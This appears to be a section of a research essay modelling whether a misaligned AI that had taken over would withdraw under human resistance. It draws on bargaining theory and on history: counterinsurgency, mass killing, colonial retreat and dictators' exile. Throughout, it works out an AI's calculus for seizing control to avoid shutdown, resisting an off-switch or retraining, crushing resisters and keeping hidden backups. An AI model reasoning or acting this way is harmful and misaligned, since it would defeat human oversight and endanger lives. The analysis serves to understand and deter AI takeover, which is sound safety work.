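Saklakov's model gives some idea of how much control could be worth to an AI whose main reason to take it is to avoid shutdown. The AI earns one unit of reward at each step while it is running. Under human control, it faces a fixed chance of permanent shutdown at every step. Seizing control has a one-time cost, after which the AI is safe from shutdown forever.

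With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk per step, staying under human control is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 units. Seizing control is worth 99 units before subtracting the losses from the takeover, because the AI uses the first step to take over. The difference is 48.75, so the AI should accept losing up to about 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% risk per step.

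The threshold is lower for a less patient AI. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is only about 3.7 steps, even at a 10% shutdown risk. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk, the AI wouldn't seize control even if doing so carried no penalty, because it would give up a step of reward now for a future it hardly values.

Saklakov models how an AI seizes control, not how it keeps it, and assumes that a takeover always succeeds. But we can use the model's numbers to calculate a breaking cost for an AI already in charge. Secure control forever is worth 100 units, and the AI's retreat value is about 50 if leaving would return it to the 1% shutdown risk. If resistance never ended, the AI should therefore leave once the running cost exceeded about half of its reward per step. Resisters would find it hard to impose that cost, but it is far below the astronomical figure at the start of this section.

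The prize is modest here because the AI earns the same amount at every step and discounts the future. At a discount factor of 0.99, all its future income is worth only 100 steps of current income. If its income grew by 1% per step forever, that value would rise to 10,000 steps. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, the same growth would raise the value only from 10 steps to 11. The prize becomes enormous only when the AI expects its income to grow about as fast as it discounts the future, or faster, for a very long time.

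### The cost of early delay

An AI that wants to expand can use its first factories to build more factories, so early losses compound. Some people therefore expect it to be least willing to share resources at the start, when humans need a large fraction of them.

Suppose the AI's industry doubles every year, so that one unit becomes 1,024 after ten years. If resisters destroy a tenth of it every year, growth falls from 100% to 80% a year and the AI ends up with 357 units. If the AI instead hands over a tenth at the start and this ends the resistance, it ends up with 922. In this example, the AI loses far more by fighting for ten years than by handing over a tenth at the start.

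But the tenth it handed over would have grown into 102 units, about a hundred times its entire original industry. Growth therefore makes early control valuable, just as it makes early resistance damaging. The AI would lose exactly as much from one year of resistance as from the handover, so it should fight if it expects to win in less than a year and settle if it expects a longer war.

These losses would matter much less to an AI that cares about the distant future. Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that the part of the universe we can reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. If resisters delayed an AI's expansion by ten years, the AI would lose about two billionths of what it could eventually reach. By the same estimate, raising its chance of expanding that far by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

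An AI would also lose very little on this scale by leaving people alone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its long-run resources. The AI would lose much more by giving people back control, especially before it has built anything off Earth. Still, if it dismisses ten years of resistance as negligible, it can't also treat a similar delay from withdrawing as a serious loss.

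So delay is a poor way to put pressure on an AI with astronomical ambitions. Delay hurts an AI that discounts the future heavily, but distant galaxies then add little to the value it places on control. An AI patient enough for distant galaxies to dominate its plans loses little by waiting, unless it is racing a rival that might claim those resources first.

An AI's impatience could also harm people. Redwood Research points out that an impatient AI would probably care less about taking over and be more willing to make deals, but it might also be unwilling to accept even a month's delay to keep people alive. An AI already in control might strip the land for quick returns instead of leaving.

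### Risk aversion and places to go

If the AI is patient and its goal is open-ended, very high stakes make it insensitive to costs but very sensitive to small differences in risk, so high stakes can favor either staying or leaving. Suppose it would have an 89% chance of eventually reaching the galaxies if it kept fighting for Earth, and a 90% chance if it left. It should leave, and making the galaxies more valuable would only strengthen its reason to do so. If the percentages were reversed, it should stay, and almost no running cost that resisters could impose would change that.

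Risk aversion can make a modest but safe alternative much more attractive. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns to resources, so that people could pay misaligned ones not to rebel. Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of honoring a promised payment. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the payment would have to be about as large as the universe. An AI with the satisfaction formula in Thornley's example would accept about $394. An AI 10,000 times less averse to risk would accept about $3.94 million, which is still affordable.

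The proposal works when payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and Forethought acknowledges that it would fail for an AI almost certain to win. An AI that already rules is closer to that case. If it has a 95% chance of keeping what it needs by staying in control and only a 90% chance by withdrawing, no promised payment will persuade it to withdraw, because a larger promise can't make up for the extra 5-percentage-point risk of losing what it needs. The same risk aversion that discourages an AI from attempting a takeover could also discourage a ruling AI from giving up control.

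Some deals may require few resources even without training the AI to be risk-averse. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that some unintended preferences take little to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them can needlessly make a cooperative situation adversarial. If what an AI wanted from control took few resources to provide, people could raise its retreat value by offering to provide it. The offer would raise that value less for an AI that also had an open-ended goal.

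The AI might also pursue its goals somewhere else. Earth is a tiny part of the universe it could reach, so an AI that could leave with enough equipment to start again might lose very little by giving up Earth. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement replies that the AI can have both Earth and everything else. People had plenty of space and still destroyed the habitat of chimpanzees. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that the AI would need a reason to leave people alone, because doing so would mean giving up something, though not much.

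Resistance could provide that reason. The chimpanzees couldn't make their habitat hard to take. The AI should leave if the resources it spends on holding Earth would gain it more in space, even if staying would gain it more than it spends. It can hold Earth and expand in space only if it has enough resources left after making all its better investments, and an AI with an open-ended goal rarely would, because it would always have another use for them.

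Costs are much less likely to make the AI give up control before it has built anything in space, when its factories, power and computers are all on Earth and leaving would mean giving up the means to expand. Once it has industry elsewhere, it has less to lose by leaving, but resisters on Earth can also reach less of what it owns. They would then have to make the costs of holding Earth itself higher than Earth is worth to the AI.

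## The case that the AI would destroy the resistance instead of leaving

An AI that finds an occupation too costly could leave, but it might also be able to end the costs by destroying the resistance. The withdrawal rule compares only fighting on with leaving, and it assumes the ruler has the same chance of victory in every period. It omits a third option for a ruler that can finish the war at once by accepting extra costs.

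### Adding a third option

The ruler in the earlier example is fighting for a prize of 100, with a 5% chance of victory per period and a running cost of 3. Fighting on is worth about 20.5 and leaving is worth 30, so it leaves. If it could end the resistance for good at a one-time cost, *K*, of 60, doing so would be worth 100 − 60 = 40, which is better than either alternative.

Raising the running cost alone will never make this ruler withdraw. A higher running cost makes fighting on worse, but the ruler already prefers to crush the resistance, which is still worth 40, compared with 30 for leaving. Raising the running cost from a lower level can even lead the ruler to attack. At a running cost of 1, fighting on is worth about 41, so the ruler puts up with the resistance. Above about 1.1, the ruler crushes it. Resisters who understood this might hold back, and the ruler would then benefit from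 its ability to crush them without having to use it.

The result changes if the AI depends on the people it would destroy. If crushing the resistance also destroyed half the prize, doing so would be worth 50 − 60 = −10, and the AI would leave.

| Situation | Fight on | Leave | Crush | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost of 1 | 41.0 | 30 | 40 | Fight on |
| Running cost of 3 | 20.5 | 30 | 40 | Crush |
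| Running cost of 10 | −51.3 | 30 | 40 | Crush |
| Running cost of 3, crushing destroys half the prize | 20.5 | 30 | −10 | Leave |

The AI prefers leaving to crushing the resistance when *K* plus the part of the prize it would destroy exceeds *V* − *W*, which is 70 here. Resisters could push the total above 70 by becoming harder to eliminate, so that *K* alone exceeds 70, or by ensuring that their destruction would also destroy more than a tenth of the prize. But an AI that prefers leaving to crushing the resistance will still stay if the resistance does it little harm. Resisters therefore have to make both continued occupation and their own destruction worse for the AI than leaving.

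Withdrawal is much harder to bring about when control is very valuable. If control is worth 1,000 and *K* is still 60, the AI does better by crushing the resistance than by leaving, unless crushing it would destroy more than 91% of that value.

### When governments attack the guerrillas' supporters

Human governments fighting guerrillas have faced a similar choice. Guerrillas are hard to locate, so some governments have found it easier to attack the villagers who feed and hide them. In a passage quoted in Political Violence at Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (2012), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino calls this civilian network "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal."

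Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, tested this idea on 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000. Mass killing, which Huth and Valentino define as at least 50,000 intentional deaths of noncombatants in five years or less, was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong, active civilian support or posed a major military threat to the government. This fits the example above, in which the ruler crushes a resistance only if it is a heavy burden.

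This result warrants caution. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler 2016), a survey of large statistical studies, discusses the possibility that civilians support guerrillas because the government has already attacked them. The records are also poor. *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars* (Kalyvas 2004) argues that people in cities write most accounts of wars fought in the countryside. Kalyvas's own research in Greece found several massacres that historians had never recorded.

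Later studies reach different conclusions about whether guerrilla wars are the most dangerous for civilians. *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas 2014) estimates a 12% probability of high levels of violence against civilians in guerrilla wars, compared with 5% in conventional civil wars and 3% in wars between two lightly armed sides. But *Varieties of civil war and mass killing* (Krcmaric 2018), which uses more detailed data on mass killing, finds that it starts more often in conventional wars. The findings may differ partly because the first study measures how severe the violence is and the second measures when mass killing begins. Krcmaric compares types of war, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that the best-supported and most threatening guerrillas are the most likely to provoke mass killing.

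Most governments nevertheless do not kill on this scale. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010) counts mass killings in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000. Smaller massacres are more common. *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) finds that governments intentionally killed 1,000 or more civilians in just under half of the uprisings with the most far-reaching aims, and that the risk depended strongly on the type of resistance.

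### Whether mass violence ends resistance

Many experts on counterinsurgency think that indiscriminate violence backfires. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Counterguerrilla Mass Killing* (Pischedda 2010) reviews the debate. Kalyvas argues that people who may be killed even if they obey the government could be safer with the rebels. He makes an exception when the rebels are too weak to protect anyone, because people then tend to submit. That exception might apply to an AI much stronger than its opponents.

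Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* uses Britain's war against the Boers of South Africa from 1899 to 1902 to study when indiscriminate violence works. According to Pischedda's summary, the rebels must draw on a small population, fight in a small area, and have no refuge or source of supplies outside it. Plakoudas's *Mass Killings of Civilians in Counter-Insurgency* (2015) lists another condition, that the local population is firmly committed to the rebels.

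Plakoudas describes several cases in which such violence succeeded. Between 1928 and 1932, Italy deported more than half of the Arab nomads of Cyrenaica, in eastern Libya, to camps where 40% of them died within three years. The rebels lost the popular support they needed to keep fighting. Saddam Hussein's government crushed the Shia uprising of 1991 in Iraq, and Sri Lanka defeated the Tamil Tigers in 2009 after isolating them from outside help.

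Sudan's war between north and south lasted from 1983 to 2005 and caused two million deaths. Pischedda found that the government's mass killing worked when neighboring countries withheld military support from the rebels, but that the rebels advanced quickly when they had it. The war ended in a settlement that gave the south a large share of political power and economic resources.

It's less clear whether the results last. Plakoudas reports that a RAND Corporation study of 30 insurgencies found that mass violence succeeded militarily in the short run but had harmful long-run effects, such as a return to fighting. Uzonyi and Hanania, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018), reach a different conclusion from civil wars between 1946 and 2006. They argue that mass killing during a war makes peace last longer because it leaves opponents less able to fight. They also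 argue that atrocities that begin after a war make it return sooner, because they create new grievances without weakening anyone's ability to fight.

None of these comparisons can settle how well mass violence works, because governments choose when to use it. It will look less effective than it is if they turn to it when they are losing, and more effective if they use it mainly when they expect no one to intervene. But an AI would only need to expect mass violence to work in its own case, not in general, to prefer it to leaving.

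### Why colonial powers held back

The colonial wars are limited evidence for withdrawal under pressure, because they only show how costs can affect a ruler that won't or can't destroy the population supporting the resistance. France left Algeria after breaking the rebels militarily, but it never tried to destroy the whole population that supported them. A ruler facing the same costs without that restraint might have stayed.

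Colonial powers sometimes showed little restraint. Plakoudas reports that during the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya, from 1952 to 1960, Britain forcibly resettled a million Kikuyu, and tens of thousands died of hunger and disease. Britain defeated the rebels, but Kenya became independent in 1963. A ruler that crushes a resistance will therefore stay only if it still wants what it was fighting for.

Where colonial powers did hold back, they may have done so because they could not destroy the resistance, were unwilling to, or feared how outsiders would respond.

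Some colonial powers couldn't have eliminated the resistance at an acceptable cost. Algeria had millions of people who might support the rebels, and the rebels had bases in Tunisia and Morocco, so Downes's conditions didn't hold. An AI could face similar limits, particularly if it controlled only part of the world.

But an AI might also be better at finding resisters. In Kalyvas's account, governments use indiscriminate violence when they can't tell who is helping the rebels. Targeting individuals works better, but it requires information that governments usually get from people who cooperate with them. An AI that got this information from surveillance could remove the resisters and keep everyone else working. *K* would then be low, and the AI would lose almost none of the prize. So the AI's need for people protects resisters only if the AI can't separate them from the people it needs.

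Merom argues that democracies lose small wars because part of the public won't tolerate the brutality needed to win. The people who would have to do the killing may also refuse. Hoeffler cites research finding that leaders in Bosnia and Rwanda had trouble using regular soldiers to kill civilians and recruited thugs instead, some of them released from prison. A unitary AI that controlled its own machines would have neither problem.

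An AI would lack the restraint that voters and soldiers provide, but that restraint has often failed with human rulers and may not have been very strong. According to Hoeffler, democracy had only a small effect on the likelihood of mass killing in the 147 wars that Valentino and colleagues studied. Kalyvas summarizes Valentino's book *Final Solutions* as arguing that mass violence needs very little public support and usually involves small groups of killers.

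**Fear of outsiders.** In 1876 the Ottoman Empire crushed an uprising in Bulgaria within two months. Its atrocities shocked Europe, and Russia declared war the following year. The Ottomans lost and had to accept a self-governing Bulgaria. In Iraq in 1991, by contrast, other countries condemned the killing but didn't stop it, and the government survived. Treaties alone don't seem to protect civilians. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2006) studied all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the main laws of war killed fewer civilians intentionally.

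An AI that ruled one region might have to worry about outsiders, but an AI that ruled the whole world wouldn't have any.

### What an AI would lose by killing people

*Strategic Mass Killings* presents a model in which rulers may spare people they don't care about because those people's work brings in revenue. One group controls the government and must give the other a share of revenue that grows with the other group's size. Killing or expelling members of the other group reduces what the rulers have to share, but it also reduces the taxes they collect. The rulers always lose by doing this if all revenue comes from people's work, but they may gain if much of it comes from oil or minerals.

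Suppose each group has 50 members, everyone pays 1 unit in tax, and natural resources bring in another 100. The rulers must give the other group at least 60% of its proportional share, so they keep 140 of the 200 units. If they removed 10 people from the other group, they would keep only about 139. Removing 25 would bring them back to 140, and removing all 50 would give them 150. In the model, the rulers therefore either attack on a large scale or not at all. In the final version of the paper, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) reported that data on countries and ethnic groups confirmed the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds.

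An AI with high independence, in Mohseni's sense, would resemble a government funded by oil revenue. But the rulers in this model kill because they owe the survivors a share. An AI that owed people nothing would gain nothing by killing them if they left it alone. Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, makes the related point that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. This point is much weaker when people are fighting the AI, because the losses they inflict give it a reason to harm them.

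The AI's need for people might also be temporary. Suppose crushing the resistance today would destroy half the prize, but after a few periods the AI will no longer need anyone. It can fight on until then and crush the resistance for the full 40. At a running cost of 3, waiting is better than leaving if the AI will be independent within seven periods. At a running cost of 5, waiting is better only if the AI will be independent within two. Running costs matter again here because they add up while the AI waits.

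### Rivals, concern for people and the risk of failure

Other AIs or surviving states could make destruction less attractive by threatening to respond. They wouldn't necessarily have to stop every attack. In the numerical example, removing fewer than 25 people isn't worthwhile for the rulers, so if outsiders reliably intervened before that point, the rulers would have no reason to start.

The outsiders would need a reason to get involved. A rival AI that didn't care about people might still attack the ruling AI while a campaign had weakened it, or because it feared being the next target. Goldstein's argument about limits on war also implies that a rival AI would have less reason to defend a rule against attacking cities or civilians if it had none of its own.

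The AI might also place some value on people's lives. In the original example, crushing the resistance is worth 10 more than leaving, so the AI would leave if it counted the deaths as a loss of more than 10. If control were worth 1,000, it would have to count them as a loss of more than 910. A slight concern for people might be enough to save them when the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing them, but it would lose more by sparing people who are fighting back. Such an AI might also look for a way to end the resistance without killing many people, but that wouldn't restore anyone's freedom.

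Finally, the attempt to destroy the resistance could fail. If the AI could still retreat afterwards with a payoff of 30, it would need more than an 86% chance of success to prefer the attempt to leaving. If failure would leave it with nothing, it would need more than a 90% chance.

A failed attempt to destroy the resistance could also strengthen it. Cederman (2020) describes how the rebels in Guatemala's civil war had little support at first but gained more because the government attacked the Maya indiscriminately. But Plakoudas notes that many Guatemalan villagers went over to the government to escape its death squads. Expecting to be massacred can also make people fight harder before they have lost. In the model of Esteban and colleagues, this happens when two groups of similar size each know that the winner will kill the loser's people. An AI that tried and failed could therefore face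 higher running costs and a worse retreat, because the survivors would be unlikely to leave it alone.

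## The case that a retreating AI would have nowhere safe to go

When France gave up Algeria in 1962, its army went home. Algeria's new government took over the ports, the oil and the barracks, but could not use them to threaten Paris. A colonial power can usually count on its retreat value because the territory and assets it gives up can't be used to attack what it still holds.

An AI that withdrew might have no safe home to return to. It would be handing back power stations, data centers and communication networks, which it may need in order to run. People who controlled them could delete the AI, retrain it to want something else, or confine it to a machine with no outside connection. Distance partly protects human enemies from each other, because an army gets weaker the farther it travels. Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AI, whose data centers may stand in the middle of human cities.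 An AI might therefore hold on to territory it didn't value much, because giving it up would put everything else it had at risk.

### How an unsafe refuge raises the breaking cost

The ruler in the earlier example has a prize of 100, a 5% chance of victory per period and a discount factor of 0.95. If the ruler is an AI that could retreat to a refuge, such as a remote data center with its own power supply, it would have less reason to hold on. A refuge that yields 2 units per period and is certain to last is worth 40, so the withdrawal rule gives a breaking cost of 5 − 40 × 0.0975, or about 1.1. If people would certainly delete the AI once it left, its retreat value is zero and its breaking cost is 5, so resisters would have to impose more than four times the cost to dislodge it from the same territory.

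| What the AI expects after leaving | Retreat value | Breaking cost |
|---|---|---|
| A refuge that is certain to last | 40 | 1.1 |
| A 5% risk of destruction during the move, then safety | 38 | 1.3 |
| A 5% risk of destruction in every period | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| Safety, but only by spending 1.5 of every 2 units on defense | 10 | 4.0 |
| Certain deletion | 0 | 5.0 |
| Retraining that turns it against its old goals | −20 | 7.0 |

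A lasting risk matters much more than a temporary one. A 5% risk during the move barely changes the breaking cost, but the same risk in every period almost triples it, because the AI would probably lose the refuge eventually. The AI would have to worry about every future human government as well as the one it made a deal with.

Even a breaking cost of 5 may be too low for an AI that expects deletion. Such an AI would lose its factories and reserves if it retreated, so it loses nothing more by using them up in the war. Fighting on can be worse than deletion only if the war destroys something the AI would still value after its own deletion, such as a stock of finished paperclips. Otherwise, no amount of damage would make the AI prefer to retreat, so it has no breaking cost.

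### A bargain over the off-switch

People could promise to leave the AI alone, but the retreat itself would make them strong enough to break the promise. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell calculates how large a shift in power must be to make such a deal fail. In the model, two sides share an income of 1 per period and cannot bind themselves to future divisions of it. Either can fight at any time to secure a share, but fighting destroys part of the income. In the case of a retreating AI, the AI is the side losing power to the resisters.

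Let *T* be the present value of all the income, which is 20 when the discount factor *b* is 0.95. Let *A*₀ be what the AI can secure by fighting now. The resisters can secure *R*₀ by fighting now and *R*₁ by fighting next period, after power has shifted.

- The most the resisters can give the AI this period is the whole income, which is 1.
- From next period on, they won't settle for less than *R*₁, because they could get that much by fighting. The most they can credibly promise the AI from then on is *T* − *R*₁, which is worth *b*(*T* − *R*₁) today.
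- The AI therefore fights if *A*₀ is greater than 1 + *b*(*T* − *R*₁).

Since *T* equals 1 + *bT*, this rearranges to Powell's condition:

*bR*₁ − *R*₀ > *T* − (*R*₀ + *A*₀)

The left side measures how much the resisters' power grows in one period. The right side is what the AI and the resisters save by not fighting. A deal fails when the growth in power is larger than the saving.

If both sides are very patient, the deal fails when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the income that war destroys and Δ is the rise in the resisters' chance of winning. A deal is therefore easier to keep when the resisters can do more damage. If war would destroy 20% of the income, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make the deal fail. If war would destroy half of it, a deal can survive even if the resisters go from no chance of winning to certain victory.

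That last result depends on war remaining destructive after power has shifted, which gives the stronger side a reason to leave the weaker side something. Goldstein argues that bargaining over an AI's off-switch means bargaining over a shift in power, because accepting one would weaken the AI. With an off-switch, the later war would destroy almost nothing. People could then secure the whole income by pressing the switch, so *R*₁ would equal *T*, and the most they could credibly offer the AI would be the current period's income. With a discount factor of 0.95, the AI would refuse if continuing to fight were worth more than a twentieth of the total.

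In Powell's model, the two sides have nothing to learn about each other, and Powell doubts that learning can explain why many civil wars last so long. Of 123 civil wars in Fearon's data that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon observed that after a few years the fighters usually understand each other's strength and resolve quite well. An AI that knew everything about the resisters could still refuse to leave because of what they could do once it had left.

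Handing over control gradually might help. Powell describes Fearon's 1996 result that two sides never fight if each small concession shifts power only slightly. One side keeps demanding a little more, and the other never reaches a point where fighting is better than giving way again. An AI could concede a great deal this way. But a concession that shifts power suddenly, such as giving up a mountain pass, can lead to war. If war would destroy 20% of the income and the AI can dictate the terms, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points to cause a war between patient sides. If the resisters dictate the terms, and so keep everything saved by avoiding war, a shift of any size can be enough.

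Farmland and housing could probably change hands without a sudden shift in power. An off-switch for the whole system is more like the mountain pass, because handing it over would shift power all at once. If the AI ran on a hundred separate sites, it could hand them back one at a time, but at some point it would have too few left to defend itself.

### Why people might attack an AI that was leaving

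People would have their own reason to distrust a retreat, because an AI that is giving up looks much like one that is regrouping for another attack. Suppose that leaving a genuinely retreating AI alone is worth 10 more to people than attacking it, while leaving a regrouping AI alone is worth 90 less. They should then attack if they think there is more than a 10% chance that it is regrouping.

An AI that expects this attack will see its refuge as worthless. In the example, a running cost of 3 would be enough to make the AI leave if people would let it go. But they won't, so it stays, and people remain under an occupation that the AI would rather end.

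Even a sincere intention to stay away would not make the AI's retreat safe, because people would know that it might want to come back once their resistance became easier to overcome. The features that would make a refuge safe for the AI, such as weapons, factories and hidden copies, would also help it return.

Powell's work suggests two further reasons for people to attack. One is that holding back gives the enemy the chance to strike first. If war would destroy 20% of the income being divided, no peaceful division is stable between patient sides when striking first instead of second raises the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. An AI moving its equipment to a refuge might be unusually exposed, and people who let it finish would lose their best opportunity to attack.

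The other is the expense of standing guard. If two patient sides had to spend 25% of all their income on arms indefinitely and a war would destroy only 20% of it, at least one of them would do better by fighting. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring it indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States paid for deterrence for decades instead, so the expense doesn't always lead to an attack. But people guarding against an AI that kept improving might expect the cost to grow every year.

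### Leaders who expect punishment

Human leaders sometimes face a similar choice, because they can lose their freedom or their lives after losing a war. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) recorded how 2,130 leaders in 164 countries lost office between 1919 and 2003 and what happened to them in the following year. About 8% of those who left by the normal rules, for example by losing an election or retiring, suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those removed by coups, revolts, assassins or foreign armies. Of the leaders removed by force, about 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died. Defeat in war made forcible removal more likely but had no clear effect on removal by the normal rules.

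Fear of punishment can keep a leader fighting after the war is lost. In *Fighting for Survival* (2000), Goemans compared democracies, dictatorships and the mixed regimes between them. Only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and suffer further punishment whether their defeat was moderate or disastrous. Such a leader risks nothing more by fighting on, and might win. Wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides. Goemans argues that German and Russian leaders in the First World War kept fighting, though they knew their effort was failing, because of what was likely to happen to them after defeat.

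Civil wars show a similar pattern. Prorok's dissertation studied government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars fought between 1980 and 2010. Leaders who were responsible for the war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and more likely to fight on to an extreme outcome. They were also more likely than other leaders to be punished if the war went badly.

Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that replacing the foreign minister shortened interstate wars that ended in defeat, which suggests that a leader can sometimes concede by letting someone else take the blame. A unitary AI would not have this option because it has no minister to replace.

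The comparison with an AI is weakest on who bears the losses from fighting. A unitary AI would risk its own resources, while the German emperor risked other people's lives, so the AI should be more careful than a cornered leader. But if it would lose those resources by retreating anyway, it has nothing left to protect and is in the same position as the leader.

### Disarming after a civil war

A retreat is much safer for a ruler that can keep its own defenses. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, thinks this explains why negotiation settled 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. After a war between states, each army stays behind its own border, so a side that trusted a false promise is not much worse off than before. The two sides in a civil war have to share one country and one army, so to make peace each has to give up the only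 force that could make the other keep its word.

Walter argues that disarming in stages doesn't solve this, because at some point each side becomes too weak to defend itself, and its enemy only has to wait until then. New courts and police forces offer little reassurance, because former government and rebel officials staff them at first.

Walter examined 41 civil wars. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of them and drafted at least a ceasefire in 16. Only eight of the wars ended in a settlement that lasted five years. Agreements in Greece, China, Vietnam, Laos, Jordan, Uganda and Chad collapsed within a year. Since so many enemies could agree on terms, Walter concludes that the obstacle was carrying them out, and that outside guarantees determined whether settlements lasted.

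An AI that withdrew to an island with its own power station, factories and weapons could still defend itself, as a state can after its army goes home. If it still needed people for electricity or spare parts, it would be more like rebels who had handed in their rifles. Greater independence would therefore make retreat safer, as well as weakening people's threats.

An expected-value maximizer might also accept risks that human fighters refuse. Walter argues that people in a civil war will often reject a disarmament plan that is 95% safe, because the remaining 5% could mean annihilation. A 5% risk would hardly deter the AI in the table, as long as it came only once. This helps anyone negotiating with such an AI, although an AI that valued survival far more than anything else might refuse the risk, as Walter's fighters do.

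### Exile

Dictators have often been able to leave the country, which was safer than trusting a successor's promise not to harm them. The successor could break that promise once in power, but couldn't easily reach someone living abroad. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera, and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia.

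Exile then became less safe for some dictators but not others, so we can see how rulers respond when their retreat value falls. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, for crimes committed in Chile, and international courts later tried other former leaders. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) compared leaders who had presided over atrocities with those who had not. The two groups once fled abroad at almost the same rate, but leaders who presided over atrocities are now about six times less likely to go. Muammar Gaddafi, who faced an international arrest warrant in 2011, fought to the death in Libya although several countries had offered him sanctuary.

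Other changes in the same period could explain the gap only if they affected leaders guilty of atrocities much more than other leaders. One such change was the end of the Cold War, during which great powers had often protected friendly dictators.

Krcmaric argues in *The Justice Dilemma* that the threat of punishment deters atrocities as well as prolonging conflicts. A firm policy of deleting any AI that seized control could likewise discourage an AI from trying, but it could also make one that had already succeeded much harder to remove.

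How a dictator fares after leaving also depends on the balance of power. Escribà-Folch (2008) found that the strength of the opposition and the international context were the main influences on the fate of dictators who lost or gave up power between 1945 and 2000. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) found that, between 1875 and 2004, outgoing dictators were less likely to face severe punishment if they could impose a constitution that stayed in force under democracy. By the same logic, an AI would be safer if it left while it was still strong and kept some influence over what came next, but people would find that kind of retreat the hardest to trust.

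An AI that ruled the whole world would have no foreign country to flee to, though it could perhaps flee into space. It might also be more dangerous in exile than a dictator. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition* notes that exile takes away people's resources and can damage their standing at home, but gives them some shelter from which to continue their opposition. An AI with enough computers could copy itself and rebuild without followers at home.

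Uganda shows why a government might worry about exiles. In 1978 Amin's army invaded Tanzania, where the previous president was living. Amin described the invasion as a precaution against exiles slipping back into Uganda, although Goemans thinks its main aim was to deal with a threat from Amin's own army. The next year Ugandan exiles and Tanzanian troops drove Amin out.

### Settlers with no homeland

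The colonial rulers most like an AI with nowhere to go were settlers. About a million Europeans lived in Algeria, and for most of them it was the only home they had known. Some joined army officers in a terrorist campaign to stop France from leaving. But the decision was up to the French government, which could withdraw safely even if the settlers couldn't. Most settlers moved to France within months.

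In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the white minority ran the government itself and fought African nationalists through most of the 1970s before agreeing to majority rule. This was one of Walter's eight lasting settlements, and Britain, the former colonial power, sent a small force to oversee it. South Africa is harder to reconcile with the view that rulers without a refuge never give up power. Its white population had lived there for more than three centuries and mostly had no other country to return to. Its government still negotiated an end to white rule and handed over power after the 1994 election, without a foreign army to protect it.

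Both governments answered to white voters, so neither was a unitary actor. Their retreat value was also well above zero, because white citizens could stay, vote and keep their property, and the new governments had reasons to want their skills and taxes. An AI would be in a comparable position only if people let it keep working and owning property after it gave up control.

Zimbabwe also shows that a ruler who gives up power can face risks decades later. The settlement held through the 1980s and 1990s, but from 2000 the government seized most of the white-owned farms. The deal was safe for someone who cared only about the first five years, but a patient AI would look much further ahead.

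### Copies, goals and survival

All these comparisons involve people, who usually want to stay alive for its own sake. An AI might not. Goldstein expects AIs to resist an off-switch because an AI can't promote its goals once someone has turned it off. This reason applies even to an AI that places no value on its own survival, but only if turning it off would set back its goals. Suppose an AI wants to protect forests and expects people to protect them 40% as well as it could with secure control. Its retreat value is then 40 even if people delete it, and its breaking cost is 1.1 again. The same AI might fight much harder against retraining that would make it cut forests down.

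An AI could also keep a hidden backup, which no human ruler can do. A backup would make retreat safer, but it could make defeat safer too. Suppose an AI has one last opportunity to crush the resistance, with a 20% chance of gaining 100 units of value, and people will destroy everything they can find if it fails. If retreat also means deletion, the AI would accept losses of up to 20 to make the attempt. If it has a backup worth 15 that would survive either retreat or defeat, retreating is worth 15 and the attempt is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 15 = 32 before losses, so the AI would still accept losses of up to 17. If the backup would survive only a peaceful retreat, the AI would accept losses of no more than 5.

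Hidden copies would make people more suspicious of a retreat, since any copy could start a return. They would also make an attack on the refuge less useful, because destroying the visible AI would not end the danger if people could never be sure of finding every copy. An attack might also give an AI that had been willing to stay away a reason to come back.

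## Who gives up first in a contest of endurance

The withdrawal rule assumes that the resisters never give up, but they can, and they have more reason to if they expect the AI to stay. The AI has more reason to stay if it expects them to give up. Whether people could outlast an AI therefore depends partly on what each side expects the other to do.

### The war of attrition

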